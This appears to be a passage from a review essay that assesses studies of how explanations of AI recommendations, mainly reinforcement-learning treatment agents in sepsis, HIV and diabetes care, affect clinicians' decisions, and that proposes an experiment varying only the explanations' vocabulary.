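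The same thing happened in the grid. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that it used only the colours of the tiles. The 20 people who described inferring a goal averaged 66%, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. These groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the first group may simply have paid more attention.

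Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate when a task is unfamiliar. If so, real names instead of coloured bars could help an HIV doctor a lot, because a doctor knows what the drugs are for. But names also create expectations. A doctor would expect an agent to aim for viral suppression and keep treating a patient with 415 copies of the virus, whereas the simulator's reward depends almost entirely on the immune response. Real names might therefore make the doctor worse at predicting this agent's actions. The study didn't test either possibility.

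### Learning a rule from a named concept

The strongest result in favour of concepts comes from a study that used a game. Sreedharan and colleagues first asked 40 graduate students to choose between two explanations of why an alternative plan was worse than the agent's. When the alternative failed, the first explanation named the missing concept, and the second gave the action that failed and where. When the alternative cost too much, the first named the concepts that raised the cost, and the second gave the cost of each step.

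Of 20 students, 19 preferred the concept-based explanation for failed plans and 16 preferred it for costly ones. However, they rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 on average, respectively. They may also have preferred the concepts for their content rather than their wording, since saying that an action failed doesn't explain why, whatever the vocabulary.

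The researchers then tested understanding with the version of Sokoban in which the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Players had three minutes to finish and knew that the fastest would get a bonus. Whenever a player broke a rule, the game displayed an explanation and restarted. One group saw the missing concept, while the other saw a saliency map and learned that it marked the areas an AI agent would focus on. The marked areas always included the switch.

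| | Concept explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 23 | 25 |
| Average time | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

The players with saliency maps took about 1.5 times as many steps and three times as long, so they averaged roughly 2.5 seconds per step compared with 1.2. They presumably spent much of the extra time working out what the map meant.

This is good evidence that a named concept can help people complete a task, but the two explanations differed in content as well as vocabulary. Players in the first group could read which condition was missing, while those in the second learned only where to look and had to discover the rule themselves. A fairer test of vocabulary would have given the second group the same rule in the machine's terms, such as "feature 12 must equal 1".

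The researchers also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those players hadn't confirmed that they looked at the explanation. Excluding them could have changed the comparison if players found saliency maps easier to ignore. The players were learning the rules of a game, while a doctor already knows medicine and needs to learn how a particular agent chooses its actions.

### Doctors' prescriptions with and without explanations

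In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to a real medical decision. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for sepsis cases taken from hospital records. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the records of 17,083 patients.

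Each doctor saw 16 patients, the first four for practice. For some patients the doctor had only the patient's data. For others, the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the agent's recommended doses, or the agent's doses with an explanation. The explanation was a list of five clinical features. The researchers then measured how far each kind of information moved prescriptions from those that doctors made for the same patient without it:

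| Extra information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Agent's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| Agent's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation influenced the doctors, but adding the explanation made no substantial difference. On average, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.2 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it 2.0. These ratings didn't predict how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations, which is a good reason to be cautious about all the ratings described above.

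This result may be partly due to how the researchers produced the explanation. The agent sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same doses to everyone in a group. The explanation listed the five features, out of more than 40, on which the patient was closest to the group's average. These features show why the patient belongs to the group, but they don't explain why the group should receive those doses. For example, if a patient's sodium level exactly matched the group's average, sodium would be at the top of the list even if it had no effect on the recommended dose.

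Several doctors commented that the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible, and they may have been right. The study is therefore weak evidence against the usefulness of good explanations, but it does show that familiar medical terms aren't persuasive by themselves. Because nobody knows the best dose for each of these patients, the study measured how much the explanations influenced doctors' choices rather than how good those choices were, and a doctor who ignored the explanation may have made the better choice.

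Diagnosis is a useful test because researchers can check the answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added. The gain from adding the map was one more correct scan for every five surgeons, which wasn't statistically significant.

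Explanations may help people more when they have less expertise. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when the AI's predictions came with explanations. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar result from Gaube and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations made doctors from other specialties more accurate on chest X-rays, but not the specialists.

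### Explanations adjusted to match medical knowledge

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found the same split between junior and senior clinicians. Their system uses a neural network to recommend insulin doses and lists the factors that raised or lowered each dose. Junior clinicians became significantly more accurate when they used the system, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Because clinicians saw the recommended dose as well as the explanation, the dose may account for some of the improvement.

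Both groups became more confident, but the senior clinicians' accuracy barely improved. This is consistent with an explanation in familiar terms increasing trust without improving judgement, though seeing a recommended dose could have had the same effect.

The method makes this risk greater. Three doctors reviewed the explanations over several rounds, and the researchers turned their objections and published guidelines into mathematical constraints. If $\alpha$ is the list of scores in the explanation, the program minimises

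$$\text{error in matching the network} \;+\; \sum_k \lambda_k\,\text{Constraint}_k(\alpha).$$

Each constraint penalises scores that conflict with a piece of medical knowledge, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the penalty. The constraints change the explanation but not the network, so a large $\lambda_k$ can produce an explanation that matches doctors' beliefs more closely than it matches the network.

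For example, suppose the network has learned from a quirk in the records to reduce insulin when a patient's blood sugar rises. Requiring the explanation to count high blood sugar as a reason for more insulin would hide this fault, which would still affect the recommended dose. A doctor would be better off with the unconstrained explanation, which would look strange but show the fault.

He and colleagues report that the final explanations agreed more closely with experts' reasoning and contained fewer items that experts considered unreasonable. That is an improvement if the earlier explanations misrepresented the network. Experts' approval can't show whether they did, so the researchers would also need to test the explanations against the network, for instance by changing a patient's blood sugar and recalculating the dose.

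### Catching dangerous advice

Explanations are supposed to help people reject bad recommendations, so a test of them has to include some bad recommendations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor and then saw a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had made up all six recommendations, and two were dangerous, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

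Doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. A simple measure of how well people distinguish good advice from bad is

$$D = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{dangerous}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{safe}),$$

which here is 83 − 29 = 54 percentage points.

An explanation that only increased trust would make doctors stop fewer recommendations, both dangerous and safe. If they stopped 69% of dangerous recommendations and 15% of safe ones, $D$ would still be 54 points. Researchers using surveys might count this as a success because doctors would follow the agent more often, but the doctors would also fail to stop 14 more of every 100 dangerous recommendations.

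The screen always showed four kinds of explanation: a comparison of Q-values in words, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three most influential cases from the training data. Since no group worked without explanations, Festor and colleagues can't tell whether they helped doctors stop the dangerous recommendations. The doctors had also chosen their own doses first, so they may have rejected an extreme recommendation only because it was far from their own.

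*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 doctors, which gave some indication of what the doctors used. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in dangerous cases and 704 times in safe ones. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. That is about 25% more in dangerous cases, but the study was too small to show whether the increase was more than chance.

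It would therefore be wrong to conclude that doctors ignored the explanations when they needed them, but there is no clear evidence that they relied on them either. Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how often they looked at it. Looking is an imperfect measure, though, because a doctor might understand a familiar chart at a glance and stare at a confusing one.

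Other studies suggest that doctors are worse at catching less obvious mistakes. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately poor antidepressant recommendations.

However, bad advice doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases on which the AI system performed poorly. Always following its recommendations would have meant choosing the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose it 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who received less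 prescriptive advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. The study varied how much of the reasoning the advice left to physicians, not whether it included an explanation or which features it used. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that advice designed to leave physicians more of the reasoning will lead to better decisions than a plain recommendation.

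### An experiment that changes only the vocabulary

None of these studies gave experts the same explanation in different vocabularies and then checked their decisions. The *Pyreal* study did compare a model's own features with converted ones, but it asked people for ratings of usefulness, and its explanations were about house prices and students. An experiment with HIV doctors could keep the agent, the patients and the layout the same and change only the wording:

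| Version | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Change the drugs |
| Model's features | Change the drugs, because x1 is above 0.42 and x7 is above 0.30 |
| Readable numbers, hidden names | Change the drugs, because marker A is above 10,000 and has more than doubled since the last visit |
| Clinical features | Change the drugs, because viral load is above 10,000 copies and has more than doubled since the last visit |

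The three explanations express the same rule, scaled as in the earlier example of an HIV patient's record. Comparing the second and third versions would show the value of readable numbers, and comparing the third and fourth would show the value of medical names. The agent's policy should be a short list of such rules, so that every explanation describes the decision exactly. Otherwise, doctors might do badly because the explanation was wrong rather than because of its wording. All the doctors should also have the patient's ordinary medical file.

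Some of the recommendations should be wrong. In one kind of error, a typing mistake gives the agent a viral load of 12,000, while the file contains the laboratory's figure of 1,200. A doctor who reads "viral load is above 10,000 copies" can notice the conflict, but one who reads "x1 is above 0.42" probably won't.

In the second, the viral load is correct, but according to the file the patient ran out of pills a month ago, and the agent has no feature for missed doses. The clinical explanation sounds sensible and might discourage the doctor from looking further. Both kinds of error should be subtle enough that doctors miss a fair number of them without help, because doctors can easily reject an extreme dose without an explanation.

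The researchers should record four results separately: which version doctors prefer, how much they say they trust the agent, how well they predict its recommendations for new patients, and how many good and bad recommendations they reject. They should report rejections for each kind of error as well as overall, since an improvement on typing errors could hide a decline on missed doses in the overall figure.

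The experiment wouldn't have to be especially large. If doctors caught 60% of the errors with one version and 75% with another, researchers would need about 150 decisions on wrong recommendations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every doctor saw two errors in each version, this would take somewhat more than 75 doctors, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. Separate results for each kind of error would require about twice as many doctors.

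With four versions, each doctor would see eight errors. If these were spread among 24 patients, one recommendation in three would be wrong, as in the simulated ward. The intensive-care doctors in the 2023 study took about 83 seconds per patient, so 24 patients would take a little over half an hour.

Explanations in clinical terms seem quite likely to help doctors notice when the agent used a wrong number, but also to make them less likely to notice what it left out. A hospital could show a short list of facts the agent doesn't have, such as missed doses, next to every explanation.
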